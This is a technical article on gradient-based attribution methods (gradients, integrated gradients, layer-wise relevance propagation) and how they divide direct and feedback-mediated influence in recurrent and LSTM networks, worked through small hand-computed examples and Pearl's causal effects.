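# Gradient-based attribution in deep networks and how it handles feedback paths

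## What attribution methods compute and what counts as feedback

An attribution method divides one output of a trained neural network among the pixels, words, or internal units that contributed to it. The output might be an image classifier's score for "rooster" or a language model's score for a possible next word. Each pixel, word, or unit receives a number, its attribution, which is positive if it raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, formally define the task as finding a contribution Rᵢ for every input xᵢ, given inputs x₁ to x_N and a chosen output S. Attribution is commonly used to catch models that reach right answers for bad reasons. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*,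 mention a competition-winning classifier that identified horses by a copyright tag on the photographs.

A typical unit in a deep network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An input usually reaches the output by many routes through these units, and in some networks a value from an earlier step is used again later in the computation. A recurrent network carries a state from word to word as it processes a sentence, and a language model uses each word it generates as input when generating the next. How much of an input's influence is counted as direct, and how much as coming through the feedback loop, depends a good deal on the attribution formula.

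### Four formulas

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output S changes with the input xᵢ when the other inputs are held fixed. Multiplying it by the input's value gives gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, where capital after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ and an investor has put 100,000 dollars into x₁ and 1,000 into x₂. The gradient ranks x₂ first because another dollar there returns almost ten times as much, which makes it the useful score for deciding where to invest the next dollar. Gradient × input ranks x₁ first because 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars came from it, which makes it the useful score for explaining the total.

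Both scores use the slope at a single point, the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the slope along a line instead. Their method, integrated gradients (IG), needs a baseline input x′ to stand for the absence of a signal, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

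In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, because integrating the gradient of F along the line gives the change in F.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the output. It starts with the output score itself, under the name of relevance, and each unit then hands its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. Write aᵢ for the activation of a lower unit, wᵢⱼ for the weight from it to unit j, and zⱼ for the whole weighted sum that arrives at j, bias included. The epsilon rule is

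Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

where ε is a small constant that keeps the fraction from blowing up when zⱼ is near zero. Relevance passes through the ReLU itself unchanged. With no biases and a negligible ε, the relevances in every layer add up to the output score, which is the property of conservation. It differs from completeness in its target: the output itself, where completeness concerns the rise from a baseline. Samek and colleagues write the equality as an approximate one, because biases take a share of the relevance and ε absorbs a little more. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, suggest setting all biases to zero as a check that an implementation is correct.

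### A small network with a saturated unit

Take two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)
y = 1 − h₁ + h₂

Let the input be x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. The sum arriving at h₁ is −1, so h₁ = 0, while h₂ = 4 and y = 5. With both inputs at zero, h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and y = 0. Raising x₁ from zero to 2 therefore raised h₂ and switched off h₁, which had been subtracting 1. But at x₁ = 2, h₁ is saturated, meaning that it is well inside the flat part of the ReLU and a small change to x₁ leaves it at zero.

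| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | (slopes, with no total to match) |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| LRP-ε, ε close to 0 | 2 | 2 | 4, with 1 more on the output bias |

IG averages the gradient along the line (2α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1, then multiplies each input by its average slope. The slope in x₁ through h₂ is always 1. Through h₁ it is 1 until the unit becomes inactive at α = ½, and 0 after that, so it averages ½. x₁ therefore scores 2 × 1½ = 3, and x₂ scores 1 × 2 = 2. LRP divides the output of 5 into 1 from the bias, 0 from h₁ and 4 from h₂, so h₂ receives 4. Each input contributes 2 to the sum at h₂, so each receives 2. With ε = 0.1, each input would receive about 1.91, and the stabiliser would absorb roughly 0.19.

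Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP's epsilon rule reduces to gradient × input whenever ReLUs are the only nonlinearity. This is hard to reconcile with Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that LRP gets past saturation by taking a discrete step from a baseline. Their example of saturation is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, where the output rises from 0 to 1 but the gradient at the input is 0. The epsilon rule gives the output bias the whole score of 1 and gives x nothing, so x gets the same score as it does from the gradient.

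IG accounts for the saturated unit in the sense that its line crosses the region where the unit was on, but this depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), h₁ is off along the whole line, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 2, and the total of 3 is the rise from y = 2. The scores also depend on the choice of a straight line. For the function min(x₁, x₂), between (0, 0) and (1, 3), IG gives x₁ all the credit, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between these answers is somewhat subjective, but they defend the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since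 found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it supplies new proofs from different sets of axioms. IG may still be the canonical choice, but only for people who accept one of those sets.

### Gradients as sums over routes

In the small network x₁ reaches y by two routes. The value of a route is the product of the local slopes along it. Through h₁ the slopes are −1 into the unit, 0 at the shut ReLU and −1 out to y, which makes 0. Through h₂ they are 1, 1 and 1. By the chain rule the gradient is the sum over all routes:

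∂y/∂xᵢ = Σ over routes from xᵢ to y of (product of the weights) × (product of the slopes of the nonlinearities)

Ancona and colleagues state this for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent layers, provided that no unit multiplies two activations. They also show that LRP-ε has the same form, with the slope f′(z) at each nonlinearity replaced by the ratio f(z)/z. The slope and the ratio are equal for a ReLU but not for a sigmoid, where the ratio can become very large near z = 0. In their experiments, LRP-ε then failed to give meaningful scores. Where units do multiply activations, as in LSTM networks, the chain rule still holds, but LRP needs a separate rule for products.

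The number of routes through a network grows exponentially with depth. A backward pass sums their contributions unit by unit, from the output back to the inputs, without computing each route separately. This takes little compute, but the resulting input scores don't show how much each route contributed.

*Playing the network backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, May 2026) recasts the backward pass as a game between two players who move from the output towards the inputs. At each unit, the player whose turn it is can stop or continue to a unit below. Stopping is the better move at a unit that is off. Crossing a negative weight gives the turn to the opponent. Each play of the game traces one route, and these routes are the framework's main object.

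In the small network, the play moves from y to h₁ or h₂ with probability ½ each, because the weights −1 and 1 have equal absolute values. It also picks up a factor of 2, the sum of those absolute values. The play ends if it reaches h₁. If it reaches h₂, it picks up a factor of 3 and moves to x₁ with probability ⅓ or to x₂ with probability ⅔. The amount collected is therefore 2 × ½ × 3 × ⅓ = 1 at x₁ and 2 × ½ × 3 × ⅔ = 2 at x₂, which is the gradient. In larger networks, the gradient is the amount one player collects at an input minus the amount the other collects there.

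A variant in which the players choose their routes, with a fixed reward for spreading their choices, yields the alpha-beta family of LRP rules. These rules split the contributions to a unit into positive and negative groups, normalise each group separately, and weight them by α and β respectively, with α − β = 1.

*Playing the Network Backward* also reports an experiment relevant to separating routes. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and measured for each image how far the distribution of routes moved and how similar the heatmap remained. The two measures were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of at most 0.19. On one vision transformer, the alpha-beta heatmap had a correlation of 0.454 with the original after every layer was randomized, although the routes that still reached the input hardly overlapped with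 the old ones. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence of similar computation. The paper's theorems are exact only for ReLU networks, cover attention only when the attention pattern is taken as given, and do not derive IG. Zimmermann and colleagues also accept that a network's architecture does not single out one game as correct.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Suppose that y = f(x, z), and that z itself depends on x. The partial derivative ∂f/∂x holds z still. The total derivative lets z respond:

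dy/dx = ∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂z · dz/dx

A University of Illinois lecture stresses this distinction before covering backpropagation in recurrent networks, and remarks that introductory calculus classes do not define the two very clearly. "The gradient with respect to x" is ambiguous unless we specify which variables are held constant.

Research on causation draws the same line for changes of any size. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, considers a cause X, an outcome Y and intermediate variables Z. Let X move from a to b, and let Z(a) be the value that Z takes when X = a. For a single case the definitions are:

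- Total effect: Y(b) − Y(a).
- Natural direct effect: Y(b, Z(a)) − Y(a). X changes, and Z keeps its old value.
- Indirect effect: Y(a, Z(b)) − Y(a). X keeps its old value, and Z changes as if X had moved.

For the controlled direct effect, Y(b, z) − Y(a, z), the investigator picks the value z. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted the natural direct effect from Robins and Greenland, who had named it the pure direct effect in 1992, and in linear models it equals the controlled direct effect. Estimating the natural direct effect for patients is hard, since the same patient would have to go through the trial both treated and untreated. A network doesn't pose this difficulty, because anyone can rerun it on the same input with a chosen value written into a chosen unit, as in activation patching.

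In the small network, raising x₁ from 0 to 2 with x₂ held at 1 raises the output from 2 to 5, a total effect of 3. With the intermediate variable h₂ frozen at its old value of 2, the output reaches 3, so the direct effect is 1. With x₁ left at 0 and h₂ raised to 4, the output is 4, so the indirect effect is 2. The gradient at x₁ = 2 is 0 along the direct route and 1 along the route through h₂. IG from (0, 0) assigns 1 and 2 to these routes, which matches the effects under Pearl's definitions, but only because the contributions of the two hidden units add and h₂ stays in its linear part.

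Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated, and whom the treatment helps only when aspirin is present. Suppose aspirin alone does nothing, and let x be treatment, z = x aspirin and y = xz recovery. The total effect of treatment is 1. Treating the patient while keeping aspirin at 0 changes nothing, so the natural direct effect is 0. Giving aspirin without the treatment also changes nothing, so the indirect effect is 0. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, which here is 0 − (−1) = 1. In linear models, the direct and indirect effects do add up to the total.

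Attribution methods still assign numbers to this function. The total derivative at x = 1 is z + x = 2, so gradient × input attributes 2 to the treatment, although the output is 1. IG from 0 to 1 attributes ½ to the direct route and ½ to the route through aspirin. These add up to the correct total, but the even split is a convention for dividing an interaction, since neither route alone would have produced any output. The gated loops of LSTM networks contain many multiplications of this kind.

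### Detaching a variable

Detaching a variable, also called stop-gradient, keeps its value in the forward computation but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. This removes every route through the variable from the gradient. In the small network, detaching h₂ leaves the output at 5 but reduces the gradient with respect to x₁ from 1 to 0, which is the direct route's contribution. Because derivatives are linear, the direct and mediated parts of a gradient always add up to the whole, unlike Pearl's direct and indirect effects, but they describe only the slope at one point.

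A second difference is that detaching holds a variable at its value for the actual input, whereas the natural direct effect holds it at the value it would have had under the reference input. For the treated patient, detaching the aspirin leaves a slope of 1 for the treatment, although the natural direct effect was 0. The detached gradient is closer to a controlled direct effect with aspirin set to 1, so in this case it is wrong to read it as the effect the treatment would have had if aspirin had not changed.

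Detaching a variable isolates a direct effect but cannot isolate an indirect one. Pearl makes the same point about fixing variables in general, which blocks the paths through them but not the direct link, since no variable sits on it. One remedy is to subtract the direct effect from the total effect. Another is to detach only one use of a variable, for example by giving h₁ a detached copy of x₁ while h₂ receives the live one. Pearl defines path-specific effects similarly, by replacing x with its reference value in some of the model's equations and leaving it free in others.

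Much of LRP can also be implemented by detaching values. Arras and colleagues prove that gradient × input reproduces LRP on transformers if the programmer detaches the right values, including the attention weights and the standard deviation inside normalisation layers. The network still computes those values from the input, so a score of zero along a detached path is not evidence of what passed along it.

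### Strict and loose senses of feedback

In the strict sense, a feedback path is a route by which a state or output from an earlier step re-enters the computation at a later step. Recurrence over time is the classic case. A network that repeatedly applies the same block to its own output has feedback, whether or not it receives new input between steps. A language model generating text also has feedback, because each token it produces (a word or a piece of one) becomes part of the input for the next. Pearlmutter (1995), in *Gradient Calculations for Dynamic Recurrent Neural Networks*, already surveyed methods for networks that settle to a fixed point and for those that do not, along with Jordan's output feedback architecture. A feedback-mediated effect is an indirect effect in Pearl's sense, with the fed-back states or outputs as the mediator Z.

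People also use "feedback" loosely for any case where a later part of a network reacts to an earlier part, and residual connections lend themselves to this usage. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, so an early layer affects the result both directly through the sum and through every later layer that reads from it. Attention creates more routes by letting each position in a text draw on other positions. Neither forms a loop within one forward pass, because no value returns to a unit that has already been computed. If y = x + g(x), the derivative of y with respect to x is 1 + g′(x), with one term for each of two parallel routes. Separating those terms can be as hard as separating the effects of successive passes around a loop.

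The two senses are close in text generation, where a model uses the same attention weights for the user's words and its own. Attention to a word in the user's question is a route within one pass, but attention to a word the model has just generated carries feedback, because that word was first an output.

### Unrolling

A cycle in the graph would give the chain rule routes without end. Unrolling removes the cycle. The reference page *Backpropagation through time* describes it as unfolding a recurrent network into a feedforward one, with a layer for each time step. A state update sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ) that runs for three steps becomes three copies of F in a row, with the same weights and separate states s₁, s₂ and s₃. A unit that fed itself now feeds its own copy one step later. The influence of an input at step t on the state at step T is a product along the chain:

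ds_T/dxₜ = (∂s_T/∂s_{T−1}) · … · (∂sₜ₊₁/∂sₜ) · (∂sₜ/∂xₜ)

If the same input enters at every step, the output's total derivative with respect to it is the sum of such products, one for each step. The product for the last step is the direct effect, and the effects from earlier steps all pass through at least one fed-back state.

Every method above then runs on the loop as it would on any deep network. The gradient sums over the routes of the chain, IG repeats that gradient along its line, and LRP passes relevance from each copy to the one before it. Detaching s₂ where it enters step 3 removes everything steps 1 and 2 contributed. The gradient and IG depend only on the function the network computes, so it does not matter how a programmer writes the loop. LRP depends on the particular layers, and Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs can receive different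 LRP scores. Two ways of writing the same loop can also receive different scores, except where LRP reduces to gradient × input.

Unrolling requires a known number of steps, and a network that iterates until it settles doesn't have one in advance. It also requires each step to be differentiable, and choosing a single token from a vocabulary is not. Long sequences take more computation to unroll, so training software often truncates the backward pass. IEEE's *Backpropagation through time* explains that the truncated version carries the state forward across segments but stops the backward pass after a fixed number of steps, which biases the gradient and misses any dependence longer than the window. For attribution, this amounts to detaching the state at the edge of the window, so inputs from before that point get a score of exactly zero even though they can still change the output.

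## A one-unit feedback loop worked by hand

The smallest network with a feedback path has a single unit, which receives its own previous value along with the input:

hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b·x, with h₀ = 0

With a = 0.5, b = 1 and the same input x = 2 at each of three steps, the state goes from 2 to 3 to 3.5. The last value is the output.

The unrolled loop has three routes from x to h₃. The input from step 3 reaches h₃ directly, with a slope of b = 1. The input from step 2 goes round the loop once, through h₂, with a slope of ab = 0.5. The input from step 1 goes round twice, with a slope of a²b = 0.25. Multiplying each slope by x = 2 gives contributions of 2, 1 and 0.5. The direct contribution is therefore 2, and the contribution through feedback is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

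### The three methods on the linear loop

Gradient × input uses the total derivative of the state with respect to the input, which is 1 after the first step, 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5 after the second, and 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 1.75 after the third. Multiplying 1.75 by the input gives 3.5. IG with a zero baseline averages the slope between x = 0 and x = 2, which is 1.75 throughout, so the score is again 3.5. With a baseline of 1, IG would attribute only the rise from 1.75 to 3.5, so each route's contribution would halve and their proportions would stay the same.

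LRP starts with the output of 3.5 and works back through the copies of the unit. At h₃, the previous state supplied 1.5 of the sum and the input supplied 2, so they receive relevance in those proportions. The same division then takes place at h₂ and h₁:

| Unit | Relevance received | Passed to x | Passed to the previous state |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ = 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| h₂ = 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
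| h₁ = 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

*MambaLRP* (2024), which adapts LRP to sequence models with a linear recurrence, uses the same fractions to divide relevance between the previous state and the current input. The column for x lists the three routes separately, so LRP splits x's relevance by route as a by-product. The gradient is also split by route if each step has its own copy of x.

These figures assume no stabiliser. With ε = 0.1, the direct, one-trip and two-trip contributions shrink to about 1.94, 0.94 and 0.45, losses of 3, 6 and 10 per cent. The loss grows with each trip because the stabiliser absorbs some relevance at every state on the way back. It is small here, but over a long loop it would make the feedback look weaker than it is.

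The starting state is also an input. If h₀ were 4, the state would stay at 4, since 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4. Even though the state never changes, x accounts for 3.5 of the final 4 and h₀ for only 0.5³ × 4 = 0.5. With more steps, the contribution of x would approach the whole 4.

### Isolating the direct part

Detaching hₜ₋₁ at every step leaves the output at 3.5 but lowers the slope from 1.75 to 1, so gradient × input gives 2, which is the direct contribution alone. Detaching only h₁, where it enters step 2, removes the two-trip route and gives 3. With nothing detached, the score is 3.5, so the one-trip route contributes 1 and the two-trip route contributes 0.5.

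Interventions on the states give the same numbers. With h₂ frozen at 0, its value when x = 0, raising the input at step 3 from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 2. With h₂ frozen at 3, the same change raises the output from 1.5 to 3.5, so the direct effect is 2 in both cases. Setting h₂ to 3 while the input at step 3 stays at 0 gives an indirect effect of 1.5. Pearl explains that the two effects add up to the total effect in linear models because reversing a change has an effect of the same size as making it, with the opposite sign.

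Only this split satisfies the property that Ancona and colleagues call Sensitivity-n, which requires the attributions of any n inputs to add up to the fall in the output when those inputs are set to zero. If the three entries of x are treated as separate inputs, setting those at steps 1 and 3 to zero lowers the output from 3.5 to 1, a fall of 2.5, which matches 0.5 + 2. Setting one entry at a time to zero is enough to determine each attribution. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient × input, IG and LRP-ε satisfy the property for every n if and only if the model behaves linearly, in which case they all agree.

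The split is thus exact and unique for a linear loop, but only for a given wiring. The single equation y = 1.75x gives the same output as the loop for every input. If it replaced the loop, the score of x would still be 3.5, but all of it would be direct.

The feedback also has to be inside the graph. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) classes IG among the methods that capture only direct effects, because an ordinary feedforward network has no connections between its inputs. IG would likewise capture only the direct effect of x in this loop if h₂ = 3 were computed beforehand and supplied as a second input. It would then give 2 to x and 1.5 to h₂. In the unrolled graph, h₂ depends on x, so the score of x includes the feedback.

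### A negative loop weight

With a = −0.5, the state goes from 2 to 1 to 1.5. The three contributions are 2, −1 and 0.5, so the direct part is larger than the output and the feedback subtracts a net 0.5. All three methods give x a score of 1.5, and this split can't be seen from that score alone. Percentages don't help much either, since the direct part would be 133 per cent of the output and the feedback −33 per cent.

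With a = −1 and only two steps, the fed-back contribution of −2 completely cancels the direct contribution of 2, and the state goes from 2 to 0. Gradient × input gives x a total of 0, although detaching h₁ still recovers the 2. LRP does worse because it starts with the output as relevance, and the output is 0. Without a stabiliser, it divides 0 by 0, and with one, it assigns 0 to both routes.

Near-cancellation causes a milder version of the problem. With a = −0.9 and two steps, the contributions are 2 and −1.8. LRP recovers them without a stabiliser, but a stabiliser of ε = 0.1 reduces them to about 1.33 and −1.14, losses of 33 and 37 per cent. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) notes that ε absorbs relevance when the contributions to a unit are weak or contradictory. Later layers of a transformer can likewise cancel what an earlier layer added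 to the residual stream.

### A loop that multiplies

Now let the state store the input, h = x, and let the next step multiply the stored value by the input, y = x·h. Raising x from 1 to 2 raises y from 1 to 4, so the total effect is 3. If x rises to 2 but h stays at 1, y rises to 2, so the direct effect is 1. If h rises to 2 but x stays at 1, y also rises to 2, so the indirect effect is 1. The direct and indirect effects add up to 2, which leaves 1 of the total effect unexplained.

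This remainder is the product of the two changes, (2 − 1) × (2 − 1). Similarly, when the sides of a square grow from 1 to 2, its area grows by 3. Widening the square adds a strip of area 1, and making it taller adds another. The last unit is the corner, an interaction that belongs to neither route because it exists only if both sides grow.

*A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) reports the interaction as a separate term, showing that what researchers often take as the indirect effect contains a "pure" indirect effect and a mediated interaction. In this example, if x changes first, raising h then takes the output from 2 to 4, an indirect effect of 2, of which 1 is interaction. If h changes first, the indirect effect is 1 and the direct effect is 2. Either order accounts for the full 3, and nothing in the function favours one over the other.

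Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Their definitions keep the other variable at its baseline value in each case, so both effects here equal 1. Their description can therefore be relied on only when the routes don't interact.

The direct effect also depends on the value at which h is held. Raising x from 1 to 2 adds 0 when h = 0, 1 when h = 1 and 2 when h = 2. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*, a mediation analysis, calls such interactions moderation and concludes that direct and indirect effects have no unique definition in general. A linear loop avoids this problem because its direct effect is the same at every value of the state.

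IG divides the interaction equally when x and h are treated as the two arguments of the product and both move from 1 to 2 together. The slope with respect to x is h, and the slope with respect to h is x. Both slopes average 1.5 along the way, so each route receives 1.5. Averaging the two orders of change gives the same result, since each route receives 1 in one order and 2 in the other. As with the aspirin, the equal shares are only a convention. They follow from the symmetry between x and h, which are interchangeable in the product and equal to each other at both ends.

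The symmetry goes away if the state stores x² instead. When x rises from 1 to 2, h then rises from 1 to 4 and y from 1 to 8, a total effect of 7. IG can now give two different splits:

- Move x steadily and let h follow as x². The direct route receives the integral of x² from 1 to 2, which is 2⅓, and the route through h receives 4⅔.
- Move x and h along a straight line from (1, 1) to (2, 4). The direct route receives 2.5 and the route through h receives 4.5.

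Both splits satisfy completeness. One starts the path at the network's input and the other at the inputs of the product, so applying IG to an internal layer may give a different balance between direct and fed-back influence than applying it to x.

Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that measures changes from a baseline, loses completeness when units multiply, meaning that its attributions no longer sum to the change in output. In the example with h = x, suppose that DeepLIFT uses the ordinary slopes at the product, which are both 2 at the endpoint. Each argument changed by 1, so each receives 2. The attributions total 4, although the output rose by 3, because they count the interaction twice.

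### Product rules in LRP

LRP has no baseline, so it divides the full output of 4 rather than the rise of 3. If we measure from x = 0, where y is also 0, the direct and indirect effects are both zero and the entire 4 is interaction, so any LRP rule for products must divide an interaction.

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) names two such rules. LRP-all gives all the relevance to one factor, the signal, and none to the other, the gate. LRP-half gives half to each. The reasoning behind LRP-all, according to the LSTM chapter by Arras and colleagues, is that gates are there to control the flow of information and are not information themselves. But in y = x·h, neither factor is obviously a gate, and the result depends on which one gets the label:

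| Rule | Direct route | Route through h | Total for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all, h as the gate | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| LRP-all, x as the gate | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| LRP-half | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Conservation holds in every row, so it doesn't help in choosing a rule. The loop doesn't show which rule is more useful in practice, but experiments on LSTM networks may. IG from a zero baseline happens to give the same result as LRP-half.

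Both rules are in current use. *MambaLRP* splits relevance equally at its multiplicative gates. Arras and colleagues compare methods for transformers, including two versions of LRP. One treats attention weights as constants, which amounts to LRP-all, and the other, AttnLRP, splits products equally.

LRP-all also follows from their result on detaching. In the loop, detaching h at its value of 2 turns the product into y = 2x, and gradient × input assigns 4 to the direct route. The function is now linear, so its attribution is unambiguous, but only because of the choice to freeze h and not x. With nothing detached, gradient × input would assign 4 to each route, a total of 8 for an output of 4.

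### Small changes and large ones

The interaction becomes negligible when the change is small. If x rises from 1 to 1 + δ in the multiplicative loop with h = x, the output rises by 2δ + δ². The direct and indirect effects are δ each, and the interaction is δ². For δ = 0.01, the interaction is 0.0001 out of a total of 0.0201, or about half a per cent. For δ = 1, it is a third of the total.

As the change shrinks to zero, only the two slopes remain. The same is true of any differentiable loop, because the chain rule adds the slopes of the routes and has no term for their product. The split between direct and fed-back influence is therefore exact for infinitesimal changes, though it may differ at another input. When the routes interact, the split for a finite change depends on the convention chosen.

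Routes can interact without any multiplication. Let h = x again, but with the next step y = ReLU(x + h − 3). Raising x from 1 to 2 takes the sum inside the ReLU from −1 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1. If only x or only h rises, the sum reaches 0 and the output stays at 0, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero and the whole change is interaction. IG gives ½ to each route. At x = 2 the slopes are 1 and 1, which are correct for small changes around that point. Multiplying each slope by the rise of 1 would assign 2 in total, twice the actual change.

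## LSTM networks: sending relevance back through gates and time

Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks date from 1997 and were standard for text until transformers replaced them in the late 2010s. They combine the additive and the multiplicative loop, since they add new content to a stored state and use fed-back values to scale other values. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tested several attribution methods on LSTMs, sometimes on tasks whose correct answers they knew in advance.

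### Two states and three gates

At step t, the network reads an input xₜ, such as the vector that stands for a word, and updates a cell state cₜ and an output hₜ:

iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)  (input gate)

fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)  (forget gate)

oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)  (output gate)

gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)  (signal)

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

The W and U matrices hold weights and the b vectors hold biases. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The dots stand for entry-by-entry multiplication.

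Two values from the previous step re-enter the computation. The old cell state cₜ₋₁ enters once, in the fifth equation, and the old output hₜ₋₁ enters four times, through the three gates and the new signal. The forget gate multiplies the old cell state, the input gate multiplies the new signal, and the output gate multiplies the signal leaving the cell.

An early word can therefore influence the final output in two ways. Its content may stay in the cell until the end, or the word may change how far the gates open for later words. Gradients and LRP both add up the contributions from the routes that reach a word, although a path-by-path analysis can separate them.

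### Why the gradient shrinks

Along the cell state alone, the slope from one step to the next is the forget gate, so the slope over many steps is the product of the forget gates. If each gate is 0.9, the slope over 50 steps is about 0.005, and if each is 0.99, it is about 0.6. Arras and colleagues explain in their LSTM chapter that all inputs get equal credit only if the forget gates stay at or close to 1. The slopes through hₜ₋₁ usually shrink faster, because each step multiplies them by a weight matrix and by the slope of a tanh or a sigmoid, which for a sigmoid is at most ¼.

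Ismail, Gunady and colleagues measured the consequences on artificial data in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). Each example was a series of 100 steps with 100 features, filled with random noise. Inside a box covering certain features and steps, they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They trained networks to tell the classes apart and took the absolute gradient at each entry as its saliency. Their overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, compares the saliency map with the absolute values of the input. It is low even for the best networks, partly because those values include the noise.

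| Steps covered by the box | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: overlap | With input-cell attention: accuracy | With input-cell attention: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The first row is weak evidence against saliency, because the standard LSTM did little better than chance and may not have used the box at all. The second row is much stronger evidence. That LSTM was right 98.6 per cent of the time, so it must have carried information from the box through 30 steps of noise, but its saliency map had no measurable overlap with the box.

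A test on brain scans supports the same conclusion. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to recognise which task a person was performing from a recording of the task followed by a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70 per cent of the LSTM's most salient features (its top tenth) came from that period. Removing those features lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2 per cent. Removing the features ranked highest for a network with input-cell attention lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6 per cent, so the LSTM had been relying on features that its own gradient had not ranked highly.

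The paper's mathematical explanation is less convincing than its experiments. Ismail and colleagues approximate the slope from one output to the next as oₜ(1 − tanh²(cₜ))fₜ and multiply these factors over all the steps. But the cell state passes from step to step without going through the output gate or the tanh, so those two factors apply only once there, at the final readout. Suppose the forget gate is 1 and the other two factors together are 0.64. After ten steps, the gradient is about 0.01 by their formula but still 0.64 along the cell state. The forget gate controls how much of the gradient survives, as they conclude, but the gradient decays more slowly along the cell state than in their formula.

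### What input-cell attention changes

Input-cell attention lets the network look at all the inputs so far, and not only the current one. At step t, it stacks them into a matrix Xₜ and computes

Mₜ = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁Xₜᵀ)) · Xₜ

The softmax produces weights that add up to 1, so each row of Mₜ is a weighted average of the inputs up to that point. Mₜ, or in these experiments the average of its rows, then replaces xₜ in the equations for the gates and the signal. Each early input can now reach the last step without passing through any fed-back state. When Ismail and colleagues added attention only to the last ten steps, saliency lasted longer than in the standard LSTM but still faded.

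The method changes the network rather than the attribution formula, so it can help someone who is free to choose the architecture, but it doesn't explain an LSTM that is already in use. It is also less accurate in some settings. When the position of the box varied between examples, the network with input-cell attention reached 77.6 per cent accuracy, while an LSTM with ordinary self-attention over its hidden states reached 100 per cent.

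LRP behaves differently from the gradient here. If LRP assigns all the relevance at each gate to the signal, an input from n steps back receives relevance in proportion to how much of its contribution is still in the cell, which is what it originally wrote multiplied by the n forget gates since then. If an early word receives little relevance by this route, the network has therefore mostly discarded its content.

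At the final tanh, the gradient uses the slope and LRP uses the ratio of output to input. At a cell state of 3, the slope is about 0.01 and the ratio is about 0.33. With the gates held constant, gradient × input therefore assigns the same cell content about 34 times less relevance than LRP does.

### Four rules for a gate and a signal

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* compares four product rules, including LRP-all and LRP-half. In the table, z_g is the gate's value, z_s is the signal's value, and the example divides a relevance of 1 between a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.8.

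| Rule | Gate's share | Signal's share | Example: gate, signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all (signal-take-all) | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| LRP-prop (proportional) | z_g / (z_g + z_s) | z_s / (z_g + z_s) | 9, −8 |
| LRP-abs (absolute-value) | As above, with absolute values | As above, with absolute values | 0.53, 0.47 |
| LRP-half (half-half) | ½ | ½ | 0.5, 0.5 |

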